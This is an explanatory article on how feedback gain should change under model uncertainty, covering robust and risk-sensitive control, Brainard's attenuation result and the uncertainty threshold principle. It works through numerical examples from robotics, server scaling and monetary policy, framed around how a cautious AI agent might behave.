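# Feedback gain under model uncertainty and conservative behaviour in AI agents

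## What are feedback gain, stiffness and model uncertainty?

Feedback gain is the size of the correction that a controller makes for a given error. The term comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system towards a desired state, such as a room towards a set temperature or a robot's hand towards a cup. Controllers usually rely on a model of the system, and no model is exact, so engineers developed robust control, a set of methods for limiting the worst outcome over a stated range of models or disturbances. In some problems, these methods produce a controller with a higher gain than one designed on the assumption that the model is right. People do something similar when an unfamiliar force disturbs their reach. An AI agent also has a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict the effects of its actions, and that model will sometimes fit badly. Would a higher gain, or something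 like it, make the agent conservative at such moments, meaning that it limits its possible loss but accepts somewhat lower expected performance?

A robot arm that lifts cups onto a shelf is handed a cup twice as heavy as any in its model, and its hand sags below the planned path. The arm could push back harder for every centimetre of sag. It could move more gently, since its motors may not have the effect the model predicts. Or it could stop and wait for a person. A software agent that adds and removes servers as a queue grows and shrinks has the same options when a new release changes how much work each server can do. It can add more servers per waiting job than before, add fewer, or add none until an engineer has checked.

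People use "cautious" to describe responding less strongly, responding more strongly and stopping altogether. *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution* (Giannoni, 2002) traces the first usage to the economist William Brainard, who proposed in 1967 that a policymaker unsure of the model should work out the best move as if the economy were fully known, then make a smaller one. Giannoni's own calculation guarded against the worst case in a range of models, and it generally called for interest rates to respond more strongly to inflation and output. In research on human movement, *The nervous system tunes sensorimotor gains when reaching in variable mechanical environments* (Maurus, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) describes the strategy of raising gains against any disturbance as "both conservative and costly". An engineer would also call an emergency stop conservative. The arm can do only one of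 these things at a time, and each is the wrong choice in some situations. Pushing harder helps with a heavy cup but is dangerous if the hand has caught on somebody's sleeve, while stopping is fine on a workbench but much less so in an aircraft.

### The feedback loop

A feedback loop repeatedly measures a system, compares the measurement with a target, and acts on the difference. A car's cruise control measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver set, and adjusts the throttle. If it opens the throttle by 4 percent when the car is 2 km/h too slow, its gain is 2 percent per km/h. In symbols, u = -Kx, where u is the action, K is the gain, and x is the error (the measurement minus the target). The minus sign makes the action oppose the error.

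Stiffness is the mechanical form of feedback gain, the restoring force per unit of displacement of a limb or robot joint. If a hand has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a push of 10 newtons moves it 5 cm. Doubling the stiffness reduces that to 2.5 cm. In a robot, the stiffness is often a number in the motor controller, so it is a feedback gain K. In a human arm, it comes partly from the springiness of muscle, and tensing opposing muscles together increases it. *Behavioral Motor Performance* (Leib, Howard and colleagues, 2024), a review of how the brain and body produce movement, credits this intrinsic stiffness, along with damping, with stabilising the body against perturbations. Reflexes and voluntary corrections add to the restoring force, but only after nerve signals have made the round trip, whereas the muscle's own springiness acts at once.

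A feedforward controller computes its actions in advance from the model, whereas a feedback controller responds to errors as they appear. Most good controllers combine the two. According to lecture slides from LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, feedforward produces the desired response to commands, while feedback deals with disturbances and with variation in the system itself, and should let as little measurement noise as possible into the loop.

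### A system small enough to work by hand

The rest of the discussion needs an example in which every gain can have a price. Let the error change from one step to the next by

x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t).

Here b is the effect of one unit of action, and w is everything else that pushes on the system. For now b = 1 and w = 0. The cost of each step is x² + u², which penalizes both errors and effort, and large ones disproportionately. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) matches these terms to the ones that readers from machine learning will know. A controller is a policy, a cost is a negative reward, and where control theorists write the next state as a prediction plus a disturbance, reinforcement learning uses a probability distribution over next states.

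To find the best gain, suppose that the lowest possible total cost from an error x onwards is P·x² for some number P. That total is the cost of this step plus the lowest cost from wherever the step leads, so

P·x² = min over u of [ x² + u² + P·(x + u)² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = -P/(1+P)·x, so K = P/(1+P). Putting this u back into the equation gives P = 1 + P/(1+P), which simplifies to P² = 1 + P. The positive solution is the golden ratio, P = 1.618, so K = 0.618. *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* (McCausland, 1972) solves this same system for a finite number of steps and shows that the best first gain is always a ratio of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. When the final error is free to take any value, the first gain runs through 0, 1/2, 3/5, 8/13 and so on as the number of steps grows, approaching 0.618.

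Starting from an error of 10, three different gains lead to these errors:

| Gain K | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total cost, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.00 | 6.40 | 5.12 | 4.10 | 3.28 | 289 |
| 0.618 | 10 | 3.82 | 1.46 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 162 |
| 1.5 | 10 | -5.00 | 2.50 | -1.25 | 0.63 | -0.31 | 433 |

With a gain of 0.2, the actions are small but the error shrinks slowly. A gain of 1.5 overshoots at every step, and three quarters of its total cost comes from the first step, where it applies an action of 15 to an error of 10. With a gain above 2, each overshoot is larger than the error it was meant to correct, so the error keeps growing. Stopping corresponds to a gain of zero, so the error stays at 10 and adds 100 to the total cost at every step until the stop ends.

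### Why a rough model is often good enough

Suppose a feedforward controller computes the best plan for this system in advance. Its actions are -6.18, -2.36, -0.90 and so on, adding up to -10. If the model is right and nothing disturbs the system, the plan produces exactly the same errors as feedback with K = 0.618. *Stability, Robustness and Performance*, a set of University of Notre Dame course slides, states that feedback is unnecessary when there is no uncertainty.

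Now suppose the true b is 0.5, so each action does half of what the model predicts. The plan reduces the error from 10 to 5, where it stays. Feedback with the same wrong model reduces it to 6.91, 4.77 and 3.30 over the first three steps, and to about 0.25 after ten. The error shrinks more slowly than the model predicts, but it keeps shrinking because each new measurement includes the error that the last action failed to remove.

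Engineers have relied on this since 1927, when Harold Black of Bell Telephone Laboratories invented the negative feedback amplifier. The amount by which vacuum tubes amplified telephone signals drifted, so Black's circuit subtracted a fixed fraction of the output from the input. *Stochastic focusing coupled with negative feedback enables robust regulation* (2015), a paper on biochemical networks, gives the formula. If the tube multiplies its input by A and the circuit feeds back a fraction β, the whole device multiplies its input by A/(1 + Aβ). With β = 0.1, an A of 1,000 gives 9.90 and an A of 2,000 gives 9.95, so doubling the tube's amplification changes the device's by only half a percent. Nearly all of the accuracy comes from β, which is easy to build precisely.

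Feedback does require knowing the direction in which an action pushes. *Funnel control* (2023), a survey of high-gain methods, considers a simple system that evolves in continuous time. If the designer knows the sign of the action's effect, a large enough gain makes the error shrink as fast as desired. The designer doesn't need to know the other parameters, because a gain that rises while the error persists will stabilise the system and level off at a finite value. With the wrong sign, the same correction increases the error. In the running example, if b is -1, a gain of 0.618 multiplies the error by 1.618 at every step. The continuous-time result also assumes that corrections take effect instantly, so it has no counterpart to the ceiling of 2 in the example.

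### Four ways to be uncertain

"Uncertainty" covers several different troubles, and they affect the gain differently.

**Known noise** is randomness with known odds. A drone flies through light turbulence, and its builders have measured how strong the gusts are and how often they come. Nobody can predict the next gust, but the builders' model describes gusts correctly. With known noise, w in the example is a random number with a known spread.

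**Unknown disturbances** are pushes whose probabilities nobody can state. Suppose the heavy cup, which is one example, adds w = 1 at every step. The error then settles at 1/K, where the correction balances the push. That is 5 for a gain of 0.2, 1.62 for 0.618 and 0.67 for 1.5. This is the same calculation as for the spring, force divided by stiffness, and it is the basic reason why worst-case design tends to lead to high gains. A designer who cannot state the probabilities may still be able to state a limit on the size of the disturbance. Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, suggests that it may be more practical to guarantee that a drone won't crash in gusts below 35 mph than to specify the probability of every gust. A disturbance can also come from within the system. When Vernade and colleagues model the joints of a simulated running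 robot as simple linear systems, their disturbance term contains all the nonlinear behaviour that the linear equations leave out.

**An unknown effect of one's own actions** means uncertainty about b. The arm's motors may have worn, or a new server may handle fewer jobs than the old ones did. *Dynamic Systems and Control*, an MIT lecture (Frazzoli, 2011), represents this as a nominal model plus a range around it. If b lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the nominal value is 1 and the uncertainty is 50 percent. The resulting error grows with the action, unlike the error from not knowing the cup's weight. When b is off by 0.5, an action of 2 misses the prediction by 1 unit and an action of 15 misses it by 7.5. A controller can reduce this error by acting less, which is the case for attenuation, meaning a lower gain because of uncertainty.

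**Missing dynamics** are behaviours that the model's equations cannot represent. Frazzoli notes that a system's fast behaviour is very hard to measure accurately, so models often omit it. A delay is the classic example. Suppose measurements in the running example arrive one step late, after the error has stood at 10 for a while. With a gain of 1.5, the errors go 10, -5, -20, -12.5, 17.5, 36.25 and keep growing, because the controller keeps correcting an error that has already gone. With a gain of 0.2, they go 10, 8, 6, 4.4, 3.2. The designer could not have found this problem by trying different values of b, because the form of the equation is wrong.

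Machine learning researchers divide uncertainty in another way. They call the part of an agent's uncertainty that more data could remove epistemic. Uncertainty about the value of b is epistemic, because each step with a nonzero action yields an estimate of b, the change in x divided by u, and averaging many such estimates reduces the noise. Uncertainty about the next gust in known turbulence is not, because a thousand more flights would leave that gust as random as before. A delay is harder to classify. Data could reveal it, but only to an agent whose model allows for delays. Any other agent will just fit a worse value of b.

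Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it now meets. If the arm gets a new gripper and b drops from 1 to 0.5, thousands of old records still support b = 1, so the agent's estimate is precise but wrong. Economists identified a similar problem long ago. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture from an online course, explains that a decision rule estimated under one policy regime, however accurately, can't forecast behaviour under another, because people change their rules when their environment changes.

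### Why known noise leaves the gain alone

In the running example, adding noise doesn't change the best gain. Let w be random with mean zero and variance σ², independent of everything that came before. The cost from the next step onwards now contains P·(x + u + w)², whose average is P·(x + u)² + P·σ². The new term does not contain u, so the best u is the same as before, and K stays at 0.618. The noise does raise the cost. In the long run, the average cost per step is 1.62σ² with the best gain, 2.89σ² with a gain of 0.2 and 4.33σ² with a gain of 1.5. Doubling the variance doubles all three, so it can't change their order.

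This property is called certainty equivalence, meaning that it is optimal to act as if the best estimate were true. QuantEcon credits it to Herbert Simon in 1956 and Henri Theil in 1957, and checks it on a problem similar to the running example by raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3. The gain stays the same, while the expected cost rises with σ². Tedrake derives the same result for linear systems with any number of variables. The proof requires linear dynamics, quadratic costs and noise whose size does not depend on the action. Under those conditions, any reason to raise or lower the gain must come from one of the other three kinds of uncertainty.

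The phrase is also used more loosely for fitting a model to data and then designing the controller as if the model were exact. This isn't guaranteed to be optimal, but it can come close. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the extra cost grows only as the square of the error in the model's parameters. The running example behaves this way. Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010) give formulas for the general one-variable case in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, and with the costs used here, the best gain for a positive b is (√(b² + 4) - b)/2. If the true b is 1 and the designer's estimate is 10 percent too high, the gain is 0.591 and the total cost rises by about 0.14 percent. An estimate 20 percent too high raises it by about 0.54 percent, roughly four times as much. With a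 much larger mistake, such as assuming b = 1 when the true value is 3.5, each correction overshoots so far that the error it is meant to correct grows by 16 percent per step.

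## Why does fear of unknown disturbances raise the gain?

Random disturbances with known probabilities leave the best gain at 0.618. A designer who can't state the probabilities can't calculate an average outcome to plan for, so H-infinity control, the main version of robust control, assumes an imaginary opponent who chooses every disturbance to do as much damage as possible. QuantEcon's lecture *Robustness* calls this opponent "malevolent" but cautions against thinking of the designer as paranoid. The opponent is a device for finding one rule that works acceptably across a set of models.

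The name comes from an older version of the method, in which engineers minimised the H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which a system amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. *State-space solutions to standard H2 and H∞ control problems* (Doyle, Glover and colleagues, 1989) gave simple formulas for the controllers that keep this norm below a given bound, and the exact conditions under which such a controller exists. In *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems Optimal Solutions and Nonlinear Control*, Hespanha credits Tamer Başar with developing the version used here, a game in which the controller moves first and the disturbance second.

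### The game, step by step

Without a limit, the opponent would push infinitely hard. The game therefore penalizes it by γ² for every unit of w². When γ² is large, the opponent hardly uses disturbances. Lowering γ weakens the penalty and lets the opponent push harder, so a lower γ represents more fear.

In the running example (with b = 1), suppose that the game is worth P·x² from an error x onwards. Then

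P·x² = min over u of max over w of [ x² + u² - γ²·w² + P·(x + u + w)² ].

The opponent moves second, so its choice comes first in the calculation. Write z = x + u for the error that remains after the action and before the disturbance. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = P·z/(γ² - P). With that w, the terms that involve the opponent add up to Q·z², where

Q = P/(1 - P/γ²).

So the opponent's whole effect on the controller's problem is to replace P by the larger number Q. The controller's half of the calculation is the same as it was without an opponent, and it gives K = Q/(1 + Q) and P = 1 + Q/(1 + Q). Eliminating Q leaves

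P² - P - 1/(1 - 1/γ²) = 0.

As γ² approaches infinity, the last term approaches 1 and the solution again gives the golden ratio. With γ² = 10, the solution is P = 5/3, Q = 2 and K = 2/3. If the error is 10, the controller applies -6.67, which reduces it to 3.33. The opponent then adds 0.67, so the next error is 4.

| γ² | Gain K | Total cost from an error of 10, no disturbance | Cost per step, steady push of 1 | Cost per step, push alternating between +1 and -1 |
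|---|---|---|---|---|
| no fear | 0.618 | 162 | 3.62 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.667 | 163 | 3.25 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.758 | 167 | 2.74 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.823 | 173 | 2.48 | 1.21 |
| falling to 2 | approaching 1 | 200 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The table stops at γ² = 2 because P also reaches 2 there, and the formula for w divides by γ² - P. Below that point, each additional unit of disturbance adds more to the opponent's payoff than the penalty subtracts, so the opponent increases the disturbance without limit and the game has no finite value. Tedrake finds such a threshold for linear systems in general.

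The number γ² also limits the effect of the disturbances. A game that starts from an error of zero has a value of zero, so the total of x² + u² cannot exceed γ² times the total of w², whatever the disturbances are. In the example, no controller can guarantee a factor below 2. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), a paper on AI agents, uses the same kind of guarantee to define a safe controller.

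### Why the opponent makes larger corrections worthwhile

When the penalty is the squared error, a push that increases the error does more harm if the error is already large. If the action has left an error of 0, a push of 1 raises the squared error from 0 to 1. If the action has left an error of 4, the same push outwards raises it from 16 to 25, an increase nine times as large.

Random noise is equally likely to push either way, so it turns an error of 4 into 5 or 3. The squared error goes from 16 to an average of 17, which is again a rise of 1. The opponent always pushes outwards, so its push adds more to the squared error when the controller leaves a larger error. This makes it worth using more control effort than usual to reduce the error, which means a higher gain.

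At K = 1 the action removes the entire error, so the opponent's pushes cannot build on each other. At a higher gain they can, because each correction overshoots. With K = 1.5, a steady push of 1 produces a cost of only 1.44 per step, but an opponent who alternates the direction of its pushes to match the overshoots can raise the cost to 13 per step. Fear of unknown disturbances therefore raises the gain only as far as 1 in this example.

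The higher gain worsens performance when no disturbance arrives, by about 3 percent at γ² = 4, 7 percent at γ² = 3 and 24 percent at the limit. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) derives bounds on this loss for linear systems in general. The bounds are small for systems with uniformly good controllability, and large where disturbances can easily drive one pattern of motion.

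Designers can also make less pessimistic assumptions about the opponent. In *The Distributionally Robust Infinite-Horizon LQR* (2024), the opponent picks a probability distribution for the disturbances within some distance of an expected one. At a distance of zero the result is the ordinary controller, and as the distance grows the controller turns into the H-infinity one. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, consider disturbances that come from other decision-makers, such as other vehicles in a convoy. They argue that treating these as arbitrary is overly conservative, so they penalise the opponent for departing from the other agents' expected policies.

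### The same gain from a dislike of bad luck

A designer can arrive at these gains with no opponent at all. Risk-sensitive control, which goes back to work by David Jacobson and Peter Whittle, keeps the noise random, with known odds, but changes what the controller minimises. The average cost gives way to

(1/θ) · log of the average of exp(θ × total cost).

When θ is positive, the exponential grows so quickly that rare, very high-cost runs count for much more than they would in a plain average. *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization* (Jang, 2026) gives the solution and proves that a game with an opponent yields the same policy. For one variable and noise of variance W, the two problems match when γ² = 1/(2θW). With W = 1, θ = 1/8 corresponds to γ² = 4 and gives the gain of 0.758.

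Certainty equivalence fails here because the noise variance now affects the gain. If W rises from 1 to 4/3 and θ stays at 1/8, γ² falls to 3 and the gain rises to 0.823. If W reaches 2, the problem reaches the same threshold as the game. The effect can be slight. In Jang's one-step example, with θ = 0.2 and W = 0.1, the gain is 25/49, where a plain average would give 1/2.

A negative θ gives less weight to high-cost runs, and in the running example a θ of -1/8 lowers the gain to 0.525. Jang calls this risk-seeking behaviour "more aggressive", but economists use the word in the opposite sense for interest rates, so it's safer to check which way the gain moved.

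### How a wrong model becomes a choice of shocks

So far w has been an outside disturbance. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent used the same opponent to represent errors in the model. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory* (Hansen and Sargent, 2001), a decision-maker has one approximating model and suspects that a different, nearby model generates the data. The opponent may shift the average of each shock by an amount that can depend on the system's present and past states.

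Because of that dependence, a shock can represent a fault in the equation. Suppose the error in the running example really grows by 10 percent per step when nobody corrects it. Anyone who keeps using the original equation will record a disturbance of w = 0.1x at every step. If an action has only 80 percent of its predicted effect, the recorded disturbance is w = -0.2u. QuantEcon lists nonlinearities, drifting parameters and omitted variables among the faults that w can represent. In each case, the next state differs from the prediction by an amount that an opponent could have chosen.

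According to Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, a decision-maker who fears that the model is wrong can still solve the problem as if the future were known and then insert forecasts. The fear changes only the forecasts. With γ² = 4 and an error of 10, the worst-case disturbances are 1.90, 0.82, 0.35 and so on, all pointing away from the target. The first has full weight and each later one has 0.382 times the weight of the one before, so the weighted total is 2.27. Adding this to the error gives 12.27, and applying the usual gain of 0.618 gives an action of 7.58. This is the same action as a gain of 0.758 applied to the original error of 10.

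Hansen and Sargent use a statistical test to decide how low γ should be. Their penalty on the opponent is proportional to relative entropy, which measures how easily two models can be told apart from data. They took a small model of an open economy by Laurence Ball and computed the worst case for various levels of fear. At a moderate level, someone with 147 observations who had to choose between Ball's model and the worst case would choose wrongly a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if the models were identical. Hansen and Sargent consider it reasonable to guard against a model that is this hard to distinguish from the original. Their test limits the fear to errors that could have gone unnoticed in past data, but it assumes that those data still describe the present.

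In Ball's model, the robust central bank moves interest rates more aggressively. The ordinary policy is most vulnerable to slow, persistent disturbances, so the opponent turns independent shocks into persistent ones, and the central bank responds more strongly to stop them from building up. The running example has the same weakness. With no fear of unknown disturbances, a steady push causes a loss of 3.62 per step, while an alternating one causes a loss of only 0.72. As the gain rises, the two losses converge until both are 2.00 at K = 1. Hansen and Sargent describe robust rules in general as flattening the loss across frequencies.

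Fear needn't lead to a stronger correction, however. In their model of household saving, the same method leads people to save more as a precaution. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) connects these games to a general theory of choice by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which doesn't refer to gain. In that theory, people who can't settle on one set of probabilities pick the option with the best worst-case expected outcome.

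### A test on monetary policy

By 2002, several studies had found that robust interest-rate rules were more aggressive than ordinary ones. Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, asked how general this result was. They used a two-equation model that Glenn Rudebusch and Lars Svensson had estimated from quarterly postwar US data. In the first equation, inflation depends on its own past and on the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its potential. A gap of 1 percent adds 0.14 points to the next quarter's inflation. In the second, the gap depends on its own past and on the real interest rate. A one-point increase in that rate's average over a year lowers the gap by 0.10 points.

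The central bank in the model sets its interest rate to one number times inflation plus another number times the gap. These two numbers are feedback gains. The baseline rule minimises a weighted sum of the variances of inflation, the gap and changes in the interest rate, on the assumption that the model is right.

| What the rule guards against | Response to inflation | Response to output gap |
|---|---|---|
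| Known noise only (baseline) | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Shocks and model errors together, limited in average square (H-infinity) | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| Shocks and model errors together, limited in peak size | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Model errors that vary over time, in all coefficients | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Model errors that vary over time, only in the effects of the interest rate on the gap and of the gap on inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

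For comparison, John Taylor's 1993 rule has responses of 1.5 to inflation and 0.5 to the output gap. The H-infinity rule responds to inflation more than twice as strongly as the baseline. It barely changed when Onatski and Stock added moderate measurement error to the data, and its response to inflation stayed between 5.84 and 6.23.

Most of the increase disappears when the opponent can no longer choose the shocks. Onatski and Stock note that shocks alone can produce the worst outcome in the two most aggressive cases, so we learn little from those rules about errors in the model. They prefer the family in which every coefficient may be wrong and may vary over time, and there the response to inflation rises only from 2.71 to 3.2. For this family they could compute which rules keep the economy stable, but not which rule has the lowest worst-case loss. The 3.2 therefore comes from the rule that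 keeps the economy stable under the largest errors any rule can handle, about 0.8 standard errors in each coefficient.

When the model errors stay fixed over time, the response to inflation instead shrinks towards 1 as the errors grow towards the largest that any rule can survive, while the response to the gap stays near the baseline. Below 1, even the original model becomes unstable. Onatski and Stock also proved that, in a simpler model where only the effect of the gap on inflation is uncertain, every baseline rule already tolerates the largest error that any rule can. That error equals the effect itself, so anything larger would allow for an economy in which the gap has no effect on inflation.

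In their explanation of the aggressive cases, the worst situation for a central bank is an economy that is unstable when left alone and hardly responds to interest rates. An aggressive rule limits the damage in such an economy but causes unnecessary volatility if the original model was about right.

Tetlow and von zur Muehlen (2000), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Misspecified Models*, found a similar split in a model where people look ahead. Guarding against unspecified errors or one-time shifts in parameters made the rule more aggressive. Guarding against the worst errors in the model's dynamics made it less aggressive, and brought it close to the rule they had estimated from actual policy. Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, gets a gradual policy from worst-case reasoning in a variant of Brainard's model. So whether planning for the worst case raises the gain depends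 on what the opponent controls.

### What the result assumes

The game assumes that the effect of the controller's actions is known. The opponent can imitate a weak motor by choosing w = -0.2u, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the action. It incurs no penalty when the motor really is too weak or too strong. The penalty therefore discourages the opponent from imitating faults that grow with the action. In the running example, the error starts to grow once the true b exceeds 3.24 if the gain is 0.618, or 2 if the gain is 1.

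Corrections also have to take effect promptly. In the earlier example with late measurements, a gain of 1 produces errors of 10, 0, -10, -10, 0, 10, 10 and so on forever, while a gain of 0.618 makes the errors die away. Engineers can also use an H-infinity bound to protect against delay, and the bound then favours a lower gain. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) uses one to limit the peak of the closed-loop response, which determines how much extra lag the loop can take before it becomes unstable. Lowering γ made the loop more robust and the controllers less aggressive.

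Finally, the objective is to hold a target that somebody has already fixed. The cost x² penalises every departure from the target, so any return to it counts as an improvement. A sleeve that catches the robot's hand enters the equation as a disturbance w, just as a heavy cup does, so a controller designed with γ² = 3 pulls on the sleeve a third harder than one designed with no fear of disturbances.

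## When does doubt about the model call for a lower gain?

Brainard's argument for smaller policy moves assumes that the policymaker knows the direction of a policy's effect but not its exact size.

### Why acting becomes risky

In *Policymaking under uncertainty*, Barlevy derives Brainard's result from one equation. A policymaker wants to hold a variable y, such as the gap between inflation and its target, at zero:

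y = x - (k + ε)·r + η.

Here x is a deviation that the policymaker can see, r is the size of the policy move, and k is the expected effect of one unit of policy. The actual effect differs from k by a random amount ε with variance σ², and η is ordinary noise. The average squared miss is then

(x - k·r)² + σ²·r² + the variance of η.

The first term is the part of the deviation that the policy is expected to leave behind. The second is the spread that the policy itself creates, and it grows with the square of the move. As in the earlier case of known noise, the last term has no influence on the choice. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

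r = x / (k + σ²/k).

Suppose the deviation is 10, k = 1 and σ² = 0.25, with noise ignored. A full correction of 10 leaves an average squared miss of 25, all of it due to uncertainty about the move's effect. Brainard's formula gives a move of 8, which lowers the average squared miss to 20. With σ² = 1, the best move is 5, and a full correction does no better on average than no move.

Even a little uncertainty lowers the response, because the first small cut adds very little to the squared miss. In the example with σ² = 0.25, cutting the response from 10 to 9 adds 1 to the squared miss through the deviation left behind and removes 4.75 by reducing the spread.

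### Planning for the worst effect

Brainard's policymaker knows the odds of each possible effect. Barlevy also solves a version in which the policymaker knows only that the effect lies in some range, and picks the move with the smallest worst-case loss. If the whole range is positive, the worst case is at one of its ends. The best move is then r equal to x divided by the midpoint of the range, which makes the losses at the two ends equal. If the range includes negative values, so that even the sign is in doubt, the best move is r = 0.

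| Effect of one unit of policy lies between | Best move against a deviation of 10 | Worst-case squared miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.5 and 2.5 | 6.67 | 44 |
| 0.2 and 1.2 | 14.29 | 51 |
| 0.01 and 1.99 | 10 | 98 |
| -0.01 and 2.01 | 0 | 100 |

If the effect could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, a policymaker who plans for the worst case moves by 10, exactly as if the effect were known to be 1. Brainard's formula, with every value in that range equally likely, gives a move of 9.23. Planning for the worst case is therefore less cautious here, but it becomes far more cautious once the sign of the effect is in doubt.

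In the last two rows, the ranges are almost the same, but the best move drops from a full correction to none, which lowers the worst-case loss by only about two points. If the true effect is 1, doing nothing leaves in place a deviation that the full correction would have removed entirely. Barlevy finds that this gives the method "a certain tail-wagging-the-dog aspect".

It also matters that this policymaker moves only once and so can't learn the sign by trying. Won and Ranade, in *Control of a Multiplicative Observation Noise System*, discuss a related problem in which noise hides the sign of the error. The best linear, memoryless rule there is to do nothing, but nonlinear strategies can do far better.

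### Uncertainty that raises the response under either criterion

In Barlevy's next example, the policymaker knows the effect of policy but not ρ, which measures how strongly each shock depends on the last. Each shock is ρ times the previous one plus new noise. The policymaker has to act before seeing the current shock, so he offsets a fraction a of last period's shock, which he does know. If ρ were known, the best a would equal ρ.

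Suppose ρ is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9. If the policymaker sets a to the midpoint, 0.7, it is off by 0.2 at either end. But more persistent shocks build up to larger sizes, so the avoidable loss is about four times as large when ρ is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. A policymaker who plans for the worst case therefore raises a to 0.77 to balance the losses at the two ends. One who thinks 0.5 and 0.9 are equally likely and minimizes the average loss raises it further, to 0.82.

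So Brainard's setting can give a weaker response under both average and worst-case planning, and uncertain persistence gives a stronger response under both. Barlevy concludes that the direction depends on asymmetries in the environment, which can matter as much as the choice between the two criteria. A policy that might be far too powerful, but not far too weak, calls for a smaller move. The 0.2 to 1.2 row in the table has the opposite asymmetry. *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* (Barlevy, 2010) cites papers by Chow, Craine and Söderström in which uncertainty with known odds also strengthens the response.

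With two targets, it isn't always clear what a "stronger" response means. Barlevy simplifies Giannoni's model to a central bank that cares equally about inflation and output, and faces a shock of 10 to inflation. If a unit of output moves inflation by 0.5, the bank lets inflation rise by 8 and output fall by 4. If it fears that this effect could be as low as 0.25, it plans for that value and protects output more aggressively and inflation less, letting inflation rise by 9.4 and output fall by 2.4.

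### The same comparison in the running example

Now let b in the running example be a fresh random number at every step, with mean 1 and variance σ². The average of P·(x + b·u)² is P·[(x + u)² + σ²·u²], so the equation for the lowest cost becomes

P·x² = min over u of [ x² + u² + P·(x + u)² + P·σ²·u² ].

The only new term is P·σ²·u², an extra penalty on the size of the action. Solving as before gives P² = 1 + (1 + σ²)·P and K = 1/P. The gain falls from 0.618 with no uncertainty to 0.414 at σ² = 1 and 0.236 at σ² = 3.

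A controller that ignores this uncertainty keeps its gain at 0.618. At σ² = 1, its average total cost from an error of 10 is 293, compared with 241 for the right gain. At σ² = 3, its average squared error grows by 29 percent per step, while a gain of 0.236 keeps the average total cost at 424.

Putting the same kind of randomness in the other coefficient raises the best gain instead of lowering it. Suppose actions are reliable, but the existing error is multiplied at each step by a random number a with mean 1. The equation is x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), and the extra term, P times the variance of a times x², penalizes the error rather than the action. The best gain rises to 0.677 with a variance of 0.2 and to 0.781 with a variance of 0.5. This calculation assumes neither an opponent nor risk aversion.

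Both calculations assume that the random coefficient changes at every step, so that past observations don't help predict the next value. But a worn motor's b is unknown and stays about the same, so a controller could estimate it, although smaller actions make b harder to estimate.

### When the system runs away

In the running example, an uncorrected error stays the same size, so a controller can always limit the danger from an uncertain b by doing less. This doesn't work in systems where an uncorrected error grows. A balanced broomstick falls faster the further it leans, and a queue of requests can keep growing if impatient clients resend their requests.

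In the system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + b·u(t), the error doubles at every step without correction, so an error of 10 exceeds 10,000 after ten steps. If b is exactly 1, the error still grows with any gain below 1, and the best gain is 1.618.

| Variance of b | Best gain, error stays put | Average total cost from 10 | Best gain, error doubles | Average total cost from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.618 | 162 | 1.618 | 424 |
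| 0.2 | 0.566 | 177 | 1.547 | 1,073 |
| 0.3 | 0.543 | 184 | 1.512 | 4,323 |
| 1/3 | 0.535 | 187 | none | infinite |
| 1 | 0.414 | 241 | none | infinite |

The gain of the doubling system barely falls, but the cost soars. To see why it becomes infinite, look at one step. With a gain of K, the average squared error is multiplied by

(2 - K)² + σ²·K².

A low gain makes the first part large, and a high gain makes the second part large. The best compromise is K = 2/(1 + σ²), which gives a factor of 4σ²/(1 + σ²). Once σ² reaches 1/3, this factor is at least 1, so no gain can shrink the average squared error.

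Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, proved the general version for systems with one variable and random coefficients. Above a certain level of uncertainty, the problem of minimizing cost over an unlimited future has no solution. The numerical experiments in *Stochastic Control with Affine Dynamics and Extended Quadratic Costs* (2018) reproduce the effect with randomness in a, in b and in both. Ding (2016) found the same limit of 1/3 for systems with reliable actions but measurements multiplied by random noise of mean 1. Ding's condition for a working strategy resembles a known result about communication. To control an error that doubles every step, a controller needs more than one bit of information per step about where the error is.

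The threshold applies to the average squared error, which a few rare runs can dominate. If b is equally likely to be 0.42 or 1.58 at each step, its variance is about 1/3. With a gain of 1.5, the error in a typical run shrinks by nearly 30 percent per step. The average squared error doesn't shrink, because a few runs draw the high value repeatedly and their errors become enormous. Someone who watched only a handful of runs would probably think the controller was fine.

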